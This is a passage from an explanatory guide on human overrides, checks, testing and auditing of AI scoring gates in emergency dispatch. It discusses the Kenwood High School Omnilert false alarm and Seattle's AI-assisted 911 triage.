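If the fault affects many cases, such as a stopped data feed, the person should be able to suspend the score altogether. Otherwise dispatchers will have to find and correct the same error one case at a time. The service needs a fallback for when the score is suspended, perhaps dispatching to every credible call, and should name in advance who can order the switch.

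### Reasons to record

A person who overrides the gate should record the reason at the time, before anyone knows the outcome. The entry can be short:

- the decision they replaced and the score on the screen
- the fact that prompted the override
- where the fact came from, such as a caller, a camera or their own knowledge of the site
- whether it concerns the event, the costs or a fault in the model

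The form should also allow "my judgement" as a reason, because otherwise dispatchers will pick whichever listed reason is closest. The service can then compare these overrides with those based on a stated fact. If the pattern among the bail judges holds for dispatch, the fact-based overrides should do better.

Recording the reasons for overrides can also expose faults in the scoring. Workers in Allegheny County corrected for many wrong scores before anyone identified the cause. If they had noted that a family had earlier reports but an oddly low score, the county might have found the missing records sooner.

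In an emergency, the dispatcher should act first and fill in the form later in the same shift. Filling it in first could delay an override to dispatch, and the harm from that delay could outweigh the value of the information.

### When overrides do worse than the score

Suppose a year's records show that 12% of the cases dispatchers held at the 10 km site were real. That is double the break-even rate, so these overrides lose money and perhaps lives. Withdrawing the power to override would stop the loss but also remove the protection against faults.

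The service should first look at the reasons recorded for each hold. If most of the damage comes from holds marked "caller sounded calm", it can stop accepting that reason. If holds for "technician testing the sensor" are almost always right, it can feed the maintenance schedule into the gate so that the gate makes those holds automatically.

A service can also treat a dispatcher's doubt as a report and let the gate combine it with the score. The Copenhagen figures show how this might work. Dispatchers failed to recognise 8% of the real arrests that the model had flagged and gave less than a full response to 35% of the false alerts, so their doubt had a likelihood ratio of about 0.23. Doubt would then lower a score of 15% at the 10 km site to about 4%, and the gate would hold the crew back. It would lower a score of 40% only to 13%, and the crew would still go. A service would need to estimate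 the ratio from its own cases.

Restricting individual dispatchers is harder to justify, because few people override often enough for a fair comparison. A dispatcher who holds 50 cases at the 10 km site breaks even if three are real, but chance alone could produce anywhere from zero to seven. Angelova and colleagues had hundreds of cases for the average judge and still considered most of their estimates for single judges too imprecise to rely on. Differences between groups of judges did persist over time, so it may be worth learning what the most successful dispatchers look for and teaching it to the others.

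If none of this helps, the service should allow overrides that hold back a dispatch only for a short list of verifiable facts, such as a confirmed test or a crew already at the site. Overrides that send a crew can stay less restricted where an unneeded run does little harm compared with a missed incident, provided that more than the break-even share of them turn out to be for real incidents.

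## Pausing for a check and making a cancellation hold

A dispatcher who doubts a score but has no evidence can ask for a check, such as a phone call to the site or a look through a camera. A check is worthwhile if the benefit of avoiding empty runs outweighs the harm from wrongly ruling out real events and from making the crew wait.

### When a check pays

Take 1,000 cases that each score 50%, so that 500 are real. A check confirms 90% of real events and mistakenly confirms 5% of non-events. Suppose for now that the check is free and instant, and that the crew goes only if it confirms the event. The crew then makes 475 runs instead of 1,000, and 450 of the 475 are to real events.

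At the 150 km site, those 475 runs cost 760,000 and prevent losses of 1,440,000, a net gain of 680 for each of the 1,000 cases. Without the check, all 1,000 runs would cost 1,600,000 and prevent losses of 1,600,000, so there would be no net gain. The next table gives the average value per case at each site.

| Distance to site | Send at once | Send only if confirmed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
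| 10 km | 3,520 | 3,372 | −148 |
| 50 km | 2,400 | 2,500 | +100 |
| 150 km | 0 | 680 | +680 |

The check avoids 475 empty runs, which saves much more at the 150 km site than at the 10 km site. It also wrongly rules out 50 real events. Reaching each of those would have been worth 7,520 after costs at the 10 km site, but only 1,600 at the 150 km site.

A free and instant check can't do harm by itself. The loss at the 10 km site comes from the rule that no crew goes without confirmation. Of the 525 cases the check fails to confirm, 50 are real, or 9.5%, which is above the site's 6% threshold. The crew should therefore go whatever the check finds, and has no reason to wait for it.

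A check, like an observer's report, can change the decision only when the score falls within a certain range. The next table gives the range for this check.

| Distance to site | Lowest score worth checking | Highest score worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.4% | 38% |
| 50 km | 0.8% | 58% |
| 150 km | 5% | 90% |

A case that scores 20% at the 10 km site falls inside the range. Checking first is worth 1,334 in that case and sending at once is worth 1,120, so a service that banned checks near its base would lose the difference of 214.

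For armed police, however, checking first can be better even close to the base. With the extra harm of 1,000 used earlier for sending officers to a false alarm, sending at once to a 50% case at the 10 km site is worth 3,020, while checking first is worth 3,347.

These figures also assume that the check's errors are independent of the model's, which is unlikely if the reviewer looks at the same blurred picture.

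### The cost of waiting

In practice, checks take time. Suppose a reviewer's work costs 20 per case, and each minute of waiting reduces the loss the crew can prevent at a real event by 40. The delay matters only in the 45% of cases that are real and confirmed by the check, so each minute of waiting adds 18 to the expected loss per case.

At the 50 km site, a free, instant check was worth 100. Paying the reviewer reduces that to 80, and a delay of a little over four minutes reduces it to zero. At the 150 km site, the break-even delay is about 37 minutes. The service should set its time limits well below these break-even points, with a separate limit for each kind of event.

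The crew can also leave immediately and turn back if the check fails to confirm the event. Suppose a check at the 150 km site takes ten minutes, and a recalled run costs 200 because the crew does no work at the site. Waiting for the result is worth 480 per case, while leaving at once is worth 555 because the crew loses no time when the event is real.

That advantage depends on the recall reaching the crew. If one recall in five fails and the crew drives the whole way, leaving at once is worth only 440, which is less than waiting. The break-even failure rate is about 13%. A service that can't reliably recall its crews should therefore wait longer before sending them.

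### When nobody answers

A time limit needs a default action for the gate to take if no one answers in time. An unanswered call is usually weak evidence about the event, so the gate should act on the score it already had, allowing for the damage done during the wait. With a score of 50%, it should send a crew to the 10 km and 50 km sites. At the 150 km site, sending a crew would have gained nothing on average before the wait, and after ten minutes it loses an average of 200, so the gate should hold.

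Using the same default at every site would do harm. Defaulting to "hold" at the 10 km site gives up 3,520 each time a reviewer is away from the desk, and defaulting to "send" at the 150 km site loses at least 640 on every case that scores 30%.

A lack of response can also be evidence. If an iPhone detects a severe car crash, it sounds an alert and calls the emergency services after 20 seconds unless the owner cancels. If nobody cancels, the crash is more likely to have been serious, because an unhurt driver can easily cancel but an unconscious one can't. The inference is weaker if the owner may not notice the alert. For example, in the feature's first winter, 2022–23, phones in skiers' pockets made many false calls from American ski resorts.

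### Verified response to burglar and fire alarms

Few burglar alarms turn out to involve a crime, and many police forces no longer answer one without a check. Seattle's police announced that from October 2024 they would respond to a burglar alarm only if there was supporting evidence, such as video, audio, a panic button or a witness. The department said fewer than 4% of about 13,000 alarm calls in 2023 involved a confirmed crime.

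Such a policy is a check that defaults to "hold". It moves the work of checking from the police to the alarm company and its customer, and a shop without a camera may get no response to a real break-in. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on C/B, which can't be determined from the 4% figure.

AVS-01, a standard that The Monitoring Association, a US trade body for alarm-monitoring companies, published in 2023, grades alarms instead of accepting or rejecting them:

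- Level 0: no request for a police response
- Level 1: a request with little or no further information
- Level 2: a person is confirmed or very probably present, with unknown intent
- Level 3: a person is present and there is a threat to property
- Level 4: there is a threat to life

A dispatch centre can't compare a level with C/B directly, because the levels are not probabilities. The step from 1 to 2 reflects better evidence that somebody is there, while the step from 3 to 4 mostly reflects how much harm that person could do. The centre would have to work out from its own records how often alarms at each level prove real, then set a separate B for each level.

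London's fire service changes its default response to automatic alarms with the time of day. Since October 2024, it has not normally attended these alarms in most commercial buildings between 7 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. unless somebody also calls to report a fire. The service said that fewer than 1% of these alarms were fires. It still attends homes at any hour and commercial buildings at night, when there may be nobody inside to call and the lack of a call is therefore weak evidence that there is no fire.

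### Three checks in the Welsh critical care hub

Some dispatch centres use a series of checks, each slower and more informative than the last. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes one such centre in Wales, where a critical care clinician and an allocator monitor every emergency medical call from a population of more than three million. They decide which patients should get a specialist team, sent by helicopter or road, that can provide intensive care at the scene. The allocator also helps coordinate the teams. The ambulance service gets nearly 2,000 calls a day, and the centre sends a team to about 15 incidents.

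The researcher spent more than 50 hours in the hub learning how its staff worked, and recorded another 22 hours in detail. The staff make three decisions about a call:

1. Whether to view it. Each call is one line on a list, with a code for the type of incident and a few words from the call-taker. Staff open more than half of the calls to read further notes.
2. Whether to interrogate it. They may listen to the call as it continues, pass questions to the call-taker, or phone someone at the scene.
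3. Whether to dispatch a team. Fewer than 2% of calls get as far as this with full information, although staff occasionally send a team without interrogating first.

Two per cent of 2,000 calls is 40, so probably more than a third of the calls that staff interrogate lead to a dispatch. Staff can read a line of text in seconds, so they can do it for nearly every call and keep the slow conversations for the few where an answer could change what they do.

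While they confirm the details, dispatchers may also alert a team that it will probably be needed, if the first description is serious enough. They are wary of committing the team too soon, because another patient may then need it more. The shadow price of a crew's time measures that risk.

#### Why the first decision suits software best

Wilson and colleagues looked for a point where an algorithm could help and chose the decision to view. Staff have little information at that point, but it is fairly uniform text in a single system. By the final decision, they are also using sounds on the phone, video from the scene, flying conditions, and knowledge of each team's equipment and likely finishing time. Much of this exists only in people's heads or on paper. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a baby crying in the background of a call about a choking child, which would prompt a clinician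 to ask whether that baby was the patient.

The staff were reluctant to let an algorithm suggest dispatches because they expected to spend time they didn't have checking where its information came from. The middle decision is also harder to learn from past cases because it has three possible results: interrogate, dispatch immediately or do nothing.

A mistake in the first decision is also easier to correct than a mistaken dispatch, which makes a scarce team unavailable to other patients. If the software only highlights or reorders calls, the others stay on the list, staff can return to them when new information arrives, and an ordinary ambulance response still goes ahead.

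Staff need help keeping track of calls. The list holds about 100 calls at quiet times and can reach 250, but fewer than 50 fit on a screen. Staff also talk to each other or to someone outside about once every two minutes, so they keep losing their place.

An earlier attempt to help the hub's staff failed, however. The service let call-takers flag calls that might interest the hub, but they flagged too many unsuitable cases and missed many suitable ones, and the hub eventually removed the feature. The flags were in effect a weak classifier, and they added work, which counts against Wilson and colleagues' view that even a weak classifier could reduce the staff's mental load. An algorithm that reads the same short lines would have to do noticeably better than the call-takers did.

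The tool would also have to learn from decisions that depend on workload. Staff open more calls on a quiet day than on a busy one, so a call they ignored in a rush might have been worth opening at another time. Wilson and colleagues suggest giving each call a relative weight instead of labelling it right or wrong to view. This suggests ranking the list so that staff can read as far down as they have time for. The study neither built nor tested such a tool, so the only support for it is observation and what the staff said they would accept.

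### What happened at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew guns on students outside Kenwood High School because of an alert that reviewers had already cancelled. Omnilert, the software the school system uses to search camera images for guns, had flagged a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of crisps.

The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

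| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert for review. |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

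The check took about two minutes and gave the right answer. Under the school system's procedure, only its central safety staff could validate or cancel an alert, and they would notify the police if they validated it. Other staff received copies of alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The principal was one of them, and her copy led to a police response by another route 11 minutes after the cancellation.

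Human verification was required only on the official route to the police. Any recipient of a copy of the alert could telephone a police officer, and neither the officer nor the precinct had to check the alert's status before acting on it. The day's events therefore also undercut the superintendent's assurance afterwards, reported in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, that a person must verify a threat before officers respond.

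#### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner reports that fifteen people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation, which arrived as another text.

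The principal needed the cancellation notice, but she told investigators that she noticed it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias in the software and attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. The student's grandfather still believes that race played a part. Investigators were told that administrators had been trained before the system went live, but couldn't confirm this because nobody produced attendance records.

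The wording may also have changed as the report passed from person to person. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of Ars Technica's coverage, reports that the principal wrote to the school officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, that doubt was dropped before officers set out to find a suspicious person with a weapon.

The report made three main recommendations:

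- The school system's safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- Senior school staff and police should train on the procedure twice a year.

The inspector general also warned that the schools lose control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News. More training and a better app do little to fix that, because neither lets the schools stop officers who are already on their way.

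#### How many of the alerts were false

The Baltimore Banner and a lawsuit describe a figure from the same report differently. According to the Banner, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required staff to notify the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit treats the figure as a finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives.

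The share of alerts that needed police is only a rough guide to positive predictive value. Software could correctly detect a school police officer's own gun, for example, and nobody would need to call the police. Reviewers could also cancel an alert about a real gun by mistake.

It does show how much depends on the human check. If officers had gone to every alert, they would have made more than 100 armed responses for each one that was needed. The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false alerts a day. With between 7,000 and 9,500 cameras, depending on the count, that would be about one false alert per camera every two years. Even at that low rate per camera, there would be 12 chances a day for a cancellation to be missed.

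#### What the lawsuit alleges

Four students sued the school board, the county, Omnilert, the principal, another school official and police officers on 17 November 2026. No court has ruled on their claims. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* gives the most detailed account of the complaint, which adds these allegations to the official timeline:

- The alert carried a 90% confidence rating, and Omnilert's own monitoring team approved the image before forwarding it.
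- The principal sent the school officer a screenshot of the student, and the officer forwarded it to the police.
- Officers were dispatched at 7:21 p.m., and at least six cars arrived.
- Officers ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

If the 90% figure is correct, it is hard to treat as a calibrated probability, because fewer than one in 100 of the system's alerts needed the police. A single alert can't settle the question, though.

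Omnilert's approval also shows the limits of a second look. A company spokesperson said at the time that the image closely resembled a gun, but the district's reviewers saw a bag of crisps, according to the complaint. The two groups reached these conclusions within about two minutes.

The parties disagree most about what the principal knew. The lawsuit alleges that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, and the students' lawyer asks whether she had the authority. School officials have said that she didn't know about the cancellation, which fits what she told the inspector general and would mean she didn't knowingly override it. Either version exposes a fault in the design. If she didn't know, the alert she opened should have shown its status, and if she did, the procedure let someone without the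 authority to validate an alert start a response to it.

The complaint also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. If that is right, they missed another check that would have taken a few seconds.

The students want damages and an order to stop the school system from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. Omnilert has apologised for what the students went through, but maintains that the review worked and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Its product can't ensure that alone, because the second report to the police went through another channel.

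### Making a cancellation hold

#### One role starts the response

Only one role, such as the safety desk on duty, should be able to send police based on an alert. Anyone else worried by the image should contact that desk. Baltimore County adopted a version of this after the incident, telling administrators to take concerns to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The principal had tried to reach safety staff, so to make sure someone answers, the role needs a deputy, a single phone number and a time limit after which the call passes to the next person.

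A single desk can be wrong, and a mistaken cancellation could leave a gunman unopposed. Omnilert also failed to detect the gun before a deadly school shooting in Nashville in January 2025. The rule should therefore cover only responses based on the alert. A principal who sees a gun or hears a shot has new evidence and should call 911 immediately. A principal who has only the picture the desk already reviewed should ask the desk to look again.

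The police need the same rule. A dispatcher who receives a report based on an Omnilert image should ask for the alert's number and check its status with the safety desk. If the danger seems too great to wait, the dispatcher can send officers first and check the alert while they are on the way. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, three times as long as the original review had taken.

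#### The status travels with the alert

A screenshot doesn't update after someone takes it. If the principal's picture had already carried the word "cancelled", the school officer would have had a reason to question it. People should therefore forward a link to the current record, which shows its status, when it last changed and who changed it. The status should stay visible when someone enlarges the image or plays the video.

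Some people will take screenshots anyway. The software can print the alert's number and "unverified, check current status" across the picture, so that every copy shows which record to check. Once the safety desk cancels the alert, the software can also block people outside the desk from opening the image, although copies already saved on phones will remain.

Written and spoken reports also need to include any uncertainty about the alert. "Camera alert, possible gun, cancelled at 7:06" and "suspicious person with a weapon" would lead officers to approach the same teenager very differently.

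#### Somebody acknowledges the stand-down

The sender of a cancellation doesn't know whether anyone has seen it, so the system should ask everyone who has opened the alert to acknowledge the cancellation. The desk should phone anyone who hasn't done so within about a minute. At Kenwood there were 11 minutes to do this.

Crews already on the way should repeat the stand-down back to the dispatcher, who should treat the response as live until they do. The record should show each unit as recalled as well as the alert as cancelled. If new evidence arrives later, the desk can reopen the alert under the same number and attach the reason, so that officers can tell a reopened case from an old message that arrived late.

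If everyone must acknowledge each cancellation, a dozen false alerts a day would require 15 recipients to send 12 confirmations each, or 180 in total. People who have to confirm that many messages may stop reading them, as with other forms of alarm fatigue. The requirement is practical only if few people get the alert.

#### Few people get a copy

Suppose each recipient has a 5% chance of missing a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one misses it is 54% with 15 recipients and 14% with three. Most people who miss it will do nothing, but any of them could cause a needless response.

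The simplest remedy is to send awareness copies only after the desk validates an alert. The 12 people outside the review at Kenwood would then have received nothing, and there would have been nothing to retract. But the principal would hear about a real gun up to two minutes later. If that delay matters for locking the doors, the school can first send the principal a notice, without the picture, that a review is under way, then send either an instruction to lock down or a notice that the review is closed.

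Copies can also multiply without anyone forwarding them. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, an evacuation alert meant for a small group of residents near Calabasas went out across a region of 10 million people. Repeated "echo" alerts followed as mobile networks became overloaded, according to a congressional report described in *Report on false alerts sent during L.A. fires calls for more regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The last message to arrive may not be the last one sent, so each should carry an issue time and an expiry time, and phones should discard an alert that a later message has replaced.

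None of these rules helps if the reviewers get it wrong. In November 2025, police went to Parkville High, another school in the county, after an Omnilert alert, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Students had to move while officers searched and found no threat. The report doesn't establish whether the safety desk had validated the alert. If it had, the check failed, and a more reliable cancellation would have made no difference.

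## Testing the gate before use and auditing it afterwards

A service can find many faults before they reach the public. It can replay past cases through the gate, then run the gate silently beside the existing process, and then launch it for only some dispatchers or sites. Each step takes longer than the last but provides information that the earlier ones can't.

### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the service runs the gate on old cases with known outcomes and counts the decisions the gate would have made. The service can compare thresholds, build reliability tables and look for differences between sites or languages without putting anyone at risk.

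A careless replay makes the gate look better than it is. The replay has to use cases that the supplier didn't train on, with the inputs as they stood at the moment of decision. Dispatch records often change later. If a call-taker added "crew confirms fire" 20 minutes after the call, the finished record gives the model the answer.

Even a careful replay tests only the software. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that accuracy on stored data doesn't show what happens when people receive the output. The model in the Copenhagen trial had outperformed dispatchers in an earlier study, but its alerts made no measurable difference to what dispatchers did during the trial.

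### Running the gate silently

In a silent run, the gate scores live cases and records its decisions without showing them to dispatchers. This reveals faults that a replay misses, such as a data feed that arrives after the dispatcher has already decided. It also gives the current base rate and the number of alerts that dispatchers would have received on a busy night.

A short silent run gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. A service that handles 100 real events a year will handle about 25 in three months. If the gate flags 21 of them, its sensitivity appears to be 84%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%.

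The existing process still decides who gets a crew, so when the gate would have sent one and the dispatcher didn't, the service learns nothing about the case unless someone checks it. Most of the checking effort should go to these cases, because they are where the gate would change the service's decisions.

The service also has to decide in advance what to do when the hidden score is 95% and the dispatcher hasn't sent anyone. Staying silent would be hard to defend if the caller then died. A supervisor can see such scores and step in, as long as the log keeps the dispatcher's original decision for the comparison.

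### Launching for some dispatchers first

Only a launch with a comparison group can show whether the gate changes what happens to callers. The service can randomise calls, so that the same dispatcher sees a score on some calls but not others, or randomise dispatchers, so that some always see the score and others never do. It can also stage the launch, for example by switching on whole districts in a random order.

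Randomising dispatchers works only if one dispatcher's score doesn't affect another's decisions. Wang and Baiocchi state this assumption, but it is doubtful in a control room where dispatchers share crews. If a dispatcher with the score sends the last free crew, a caller to a dispatcher without the score has to wait. The trial then counts that delay against the group without the score, which makes the gate look better than it is. Randomising whole districts avoids most of this problem if they don't share crews. Either way, the service should measure response times for every call, because much of the harm from Chicago's gunshot alerts was to callers whose emergencies had nothing to do with gunfire.

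A launch can also involve too few real events to show whether the gate helps. Suppose that 76% of real events get a response without the gate and 82% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a trial needs about 720 real events in each group. A service with 100 real events a year would need more than 14 years to fill both groups. It could pool its trial with other services or measure something more frequent, such as the time dispatchers take to decide, though this measure would give only indirect evidence of benefit.

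### Why the effect of a score changes with use

A dispatcher may treat a score differently after six months than at first. Some people come to follow it without checking, some start to ignore it, and others learn when to trust it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

They separate four effects. The invented figures below show how a service could measure these effects in the sixth month of a launch, using the share of real events that get a response.

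| Dispatchers in month six | Real events that get a response |
|---|---|
| Have never had the score | 76% |
| Got the score for the first time this month | 84% |
| Have had the score since the launch | 79% |
| Had the score since the launch and lost it this month | 72% |

The immediate effect is the gain from seeing the score for the first time, here 84% minus 76%, or 8 points. The habituation effect is the change from long use, here 79% minus 84%, or a loss of 5 points. These add up to the global effect, a gain of 3 points, which is what the service gets if everyone has the score all the time. The skilling effect compares dispatchers who have just lost the score with those who never had it. In this example it is a loss of 4 points, so dispatchers have become worse at working without the score.

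Reporting only the 3-point gain would make the tool look mildly useful. The separate effects show that it was much more useful at first, so refresher training, or showing the score only where it helps most, might recover some of the loss. They don't show why the benefit faded. Dispatchers could have become too trusting or too dismissive, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. If the tool had instead done harm at first and helped later, dispatchers would need to practise on realistic cases before using the score on live calls.

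#### What drift does to a trial of individual calls

Randomising calls gives a biased estimate of the score's benefit if dispatchers' behaviour changes with exposure to it. Suppose that when dispatchers first see the score, crews reach 10 more of every 100 real events, but constant use eventually removes 8 of those 10. In a trial that shows the score on half the calls, dispatchers get half the exposure. If the loss is proportional to exposure, they lose 4 of the 10, so the measured gain is 6, compared with an eventual gain of 2 after a full launch.

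The bias can also go the other way. If dispatchers gradually learn when to trust the score, a trial that shows it on only half their calls will understate the eventual benefit. They may also apply what they have learned to calls without a score, which improves the comparison group and shrinks the measured difference. The Copenhagen trial randomised calls, so its result can't show what dispatchers would do after seeing every alert for a year.

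#### A trial that separates the effects

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some dispatchers have the score throughout, some never have it, some start at staggered dates, and some stop at staggered dates. At any later date, the trial contains all four groups in the table.

The paper also gives a formula for the group sizes that minimize the worst-case error. With 40 dispatchers and two periods, it gives about 13 who never have the score, 10 who always have it, 10 who have it only in the second period and 7 who have it only in the first. The group that never has the score is the largest because three of the four effects are measured against it, while only one is measured using the group that stops.

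A trial with more periods needs more dispatchers. A six-month trial with monthly changes needs at least 12 just to put one on each schedule, and one per schedule would give very imprecise results. For a small centre, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering the simpler design, in which half the dispatchers always have the score and half never do. That design estimates the global effect more precisely but can't separate the other effects. The model also has to stay the same during the trial, so the supplier must hold back its updates.

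### The misses that nobody records

The service usually learns whether an event was real if it sends a crew, but often nobody finds out if the gate holds the dispatch. Statisticians call this a missing-label problem, where a label is the known outcome of a case. It makes the gate look better than it is, because the records include its false alarms but omit many of its misses.

If a service records every held case as a non-event, a model retrained on those records will learn that low-scoring cases are safe, and each new version will repeat the previous version's mistakes with more confidence.

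The most reliable remedy is to check a random sample of held cases. Suppose the gate held 1,000 cases last quarter, and the service checks 50 at random and finds that one was real. The best estimate is then 20 misses among the 1,000. But one event is very little evidence, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to about 104 misses.

That range matters when the service reports its sensitivity. Say the gate sent crews to 85 real events in the same quarter.

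| Real events among the held cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None recorded, because nobody checked | 100% |
| 1 (low end of the range) | 99% |
| 20 (best estimate) | 81% |
| 104 (high end of the range) | 45% |

Fifty checks can therefore be enough to rule out 100%, but not to judge whether the gate is good. Checking 400 cases and finding eight real ones would give the same estimate of 20 misses, with a range of about 11 to 35.

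The service can learn more from the same number of checks by checking a larger share of the cases that scored just below the threshold, as long as every held case has a known chance of selection. Suppose it checks one in 4 of the 200 cases nearest the threshold and one in 16 of the other 800, and finds one real event in each group. The first event represents 4 misses and the second 16, so the estimated total is again 20. A service that checks only suspicious-looking cases can't calculate this estimate.

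The service can check an event without making a full run. A phone call the next day might cost very little, while fifty runs to the 10 km site would cost 24,000. But a call the next day comes too late to help anyone, and a quick one may not settle whether the event was real. For dangerous events, the service should check while help could still make a difference, and accept the higher cost.

Outside records can fill in more of the missing outcomes. A hospital register can show that a patient whose call got no ambulance arrived by car with a heart attack, and a fire investigator's file can show when a fire began. The service has to match these records to its calls by time and place, and some matches will be wrong. Registers also omit people who never sought care.

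Later reports, such as repeat calls, complaints and insurance claims, are the cheapest source but also the most biased. They mostly reveal serious events and underrepresent people who find it hard to complain. They can prove that a miss happened, but their absence is weak evidence that none did.

### Events that never produce a score

Checking held cases can't reveal events that the system never detected. In January 2025, a gunman opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing one student and then himself. The school had Omnilert, the camera software that later mistook a bag of crisps for a gun at Kenwood High School, but it raised no alert.

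Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the weapon was not visible because of where the gunman and the firearm were, according to Futurism. By his account, the system did not fail to recognise the gun, because the gun did not appear on any camera. A school district spokesperson similarly said that the product works, but not "in every instance, in every spot".

If that account is right, no threshold would have helped. Even a gate that sent police to every image scoring above 1% would have missed this gun, because it had no image of it. If cameras cover 80% of the places where a gun might appear, and the model flags 85% of the guns in view, the system's overall sensitivity is 68%. Lowering the threshold can raise that figure to 80% at most.

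In 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student whose arm was grazed by a bullet, sued Omnilert and System Integrations, which installed and maintained the system. He alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known about serious limits on detection, and contrasts them with its marketing, which promised "unparalleled reliability" and detection before a shot. These allegations bear on what a buyer should ask, because a supplier can quote an accurate sensitivity for visible guns while the buyer assumes that it covers all guns.

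A buyer should ask for both parts of the calculation and test the first one on site. Staff can carry a harmless dummy through the building on a day when it is closed, after telling the police, and record where the system detects nothing. For other sensors, the service can compare an independent list of real events with the gate's log and count the events with no entry. If these tests find gaps, more cameras or a different kind of sensor may help more than a better model.

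David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, says he has never seen a school shooting in which notification was lacking. If people usually raise the alarm within seconds, an automatic alert prevents little extra harm, so B is small even when the detection works. His remark doesn't settle the value of an alert before the first shot, which is what was advertised.

### Seattle's prompts to send callers elsewhere

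Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls for three years without publishing any evidence about what happened to the callers. The software, from the Danish company Corti, monitors every medical 911 call. When a call seems suitable for a nurse line in Texas, the software prompts the dispatcher to transfer it, and the dispatcher can ignore the prompt without penalty. The prompts recommend a lesser response, so the dangerous mistake is to transfer someone who needed an ambulance quickly.

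The department first used Corti's AI only to check completed calls, for example to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. Live prompts began in December 2023. A 2024 Corti news release credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line, but *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the department later corrected this to 32%. The department's medical director had also hoped that dispatchers would use the nurse line at more similar rates, but they didn't. He still said that the department had validated the system and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls.

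An increase in transfers shows only that dispatchers' behaviour changed. The 32% figure would be the same whether the extra patients had minor problems and the prompts freed ambulances for others, or some were seriously ill and the prompts did harm. In May 2026 the department had no measures of patient outcomes to share.

Some outcomes are missing because of a contract. Nurses can order an ambulance for a caller, but in 2022 the department exempted those ambulances from the city's time standards and stopped tracking them, according to Beekman, in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. That year Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than 10 hours after a transfer and later died without receiving care, according to her estate's lawsuit, which the ambulance company settled in 2026. The live prompts didn't exist yet, but the city can't tell how often such waits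 have happened since, with or without a prompt. Some other cities with nurse lines do track these waits.

#### The 2019 warning and the calls for a suspension

In 2019 a city technology officer warned the department that using AI on medical calls could worsen bias. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) lists accent, disability and race among her concerns. She suggested ways to reduce the risk, including a plan for sharing details with the public, but her recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The city also never reviewed the system under its surveillance ordinance.

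When the warning became public in November 2026, experts called on the department to suspend the AI until it completes a public evaluation. City officials replied that dispatchers make the final decision and are trained in fairness, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary produced partly with AI tools. It adds that the mayor's office has promised a public update in early 2027 on all the city's uses of AI. The University of Washington is evaluating the system but has not reported any results.

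The officials' reply doesn't address the warning. If the software misinterprets some accents and prompts more transfers for those callers, each prompt may still look reasonable to the dispatcher who gets it. Someone would have to compare prompts and outcomes across groups to see the pattern. No public evidence shows whether Seattle's system has this fault.

The department could meet the critics' main demand and continue the evaluation as a silent run, hiding the prompts but still recording them. Evaluators could then see which callers the AI would have diverted and what happened to them. The AI would still listen to callers, which some critics also object to, and the city would first have to start tracking the nurse line's ambulances.

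### What to log

An audit needs a record of each case as it stood at the time, including cases where the gate held:

- the score, the threshold and the version of the model
- which inputs were missing or late
- any observer's report, and whether the observer had already seen the score
- the gate's decision, any override and the reason for it
- which crews were free, when one left and when it arrived
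- the outcome, how the service learned it, and whether the case was part of a random check

The log should distinguish "no event" from "outcome unknown". It should also record the site and, where the law allows, enough about the caller's language and other characteristics to compare groups. If privacy rules prevent that, the service can test the gate on recorded or acted calls in different accents, which shows differences in scores but not in real outcomes.

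### When to suspend the gate

Before launch, the service should write down the limits at which it will suspend the system, because nobody has a reason to defend it yet. The table lists the main signals.

| Signal | What it may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Real events no longer match the scores | The base rate, a sensor or the model has changed | Recalibrate, and suspend the gate if many cases fall on the wrong side of the threshold |
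| Almost no overrides | The gate is very good, or dispatchers have stopped checking it | Run drills that include known errors |
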